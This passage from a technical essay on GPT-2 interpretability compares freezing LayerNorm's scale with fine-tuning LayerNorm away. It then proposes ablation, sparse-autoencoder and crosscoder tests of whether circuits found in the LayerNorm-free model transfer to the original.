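His paper uses "freezing" for two different operations. Suppose two tokens have σ = 2 and σ = 4. Freezing σ for one prompt, as in circuit tracing, still divides their vectors by 2 and 4, so the output stays the same until a researcher changes something. Replacing both values with a constant of 3 makes the first vector a third too short and the second a third too long. GPT-2 breaks when every layer uses such constants. This failure shows that the original weights depend on σ varying between tokens, but it is not evidence against freezing σ for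 one prompt.

If a model can be fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, σ is less likely to perform a complicated computation that nothing else could replace. But the original model can still use σ for simpler purposes, such as regulating confidence. Studying a model with σ frozen won't reveal these uses, even though the model performs almost as well without LayerNorm.

The loss after removal is also a poor measure of the error from freezing. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small raises its loss by only a few hundredths, while freezing the final σ in the original gives an average error about half the size of the heads' direct effects. To check whether freezing is safe for a particular question, researchers can repeat an ablation in the original model with σ frozen and with σ free to change. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this for backup heads and found that most of their response was real.

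### Which model suits which purpose?

| Purpose | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| Explain one capable model as fully as possible, or prove statements about it | LayerNorm-free model |
| Find circuits that may also exist in GPT-2 | LayerNorm-free model, then check each one in the original |
| Explain a particular answer from a large or deployed model | Original model with σ frozen, then interventions with σ free |
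| Study confidence, self-repair or long first-token vectors | Original model with σ free |

For most current models, freezing is the only practical choice, since nobody has published a large modern model with all of its normalization removed.

Researchers who want to understand the original GPT-2 may not save much effort by finding a circuit in the LayerNorm-free version, because they still have to check it in the original. The LayerNorm-free model is most useful when its exact calculations greatly reduce the number of candidate circuits to check.

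### A direct test of transfer

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of whether circuits found in a LayerNorm-free model also explain the original. The released GPT-2 models make one fairly easy. They all started from the same weights, so researchers can compare each head or neuron with the one in the same position, without first having to match up the models' coordinates. The test could work like this:

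1. Choose several behaviors in advance, including one that probably depends on σ, such as the model's confidence on repeated text.
2. Find a circuit for each behavior in the LayerNorm-free model and predict what will happen when each component is ablated.
3. Ablate the same components in the LayerNorm-free, vanilla fine-tuned and original models, letting σ change wherever there is one.
4. Compare both the ranking and the size of the effects with the predictions.
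5. As a baseline, find circuits in the vanilla fine-tuned model and test them in the original.

Suppose a circuit accounts for 90% of a behavior in the LayerNorm-free model but only 60% in the original. If circuits found in the vanilla fine-tuned model show the same drop when tested in the original, ordinary fine-tuning could explain it. If they still account for 85% of the behavior in the original, removing LayerNorm is the more likely cause. Repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

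A second test could compare the two models' features. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) compared existing GPT-2 SAEs with new ones trained on a GPT-2 model with some of its weights pruned, using the same training text and the same three locations in the model. The same design would work for the vanilla and LayerNorm-free models, with transfer tested in both directions and results for first tokens reported separately.

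*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studies crosscoders, another useful tool. A crosscoder learns one set of features for a base model and its fine-tuned version together, so researchers can see which features the two share and which have changed. Training one crosscoder on GPT-2 and its LayerNorm-free version, and another on GPT-2 and the vanilla fine-tuned model, would help separate the effects of removing LayerNorm from those of fine-tuning.

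If findings from the LayerNorm-free model transferred poorly to the original, researchers could try distillation, training the LayerNorm-free model to match the original's probabilities for every possible next token rather than only to predict the next token in the text. This should bring the two models' outputs closer together, but they could still produce the same outputs through different circuits.
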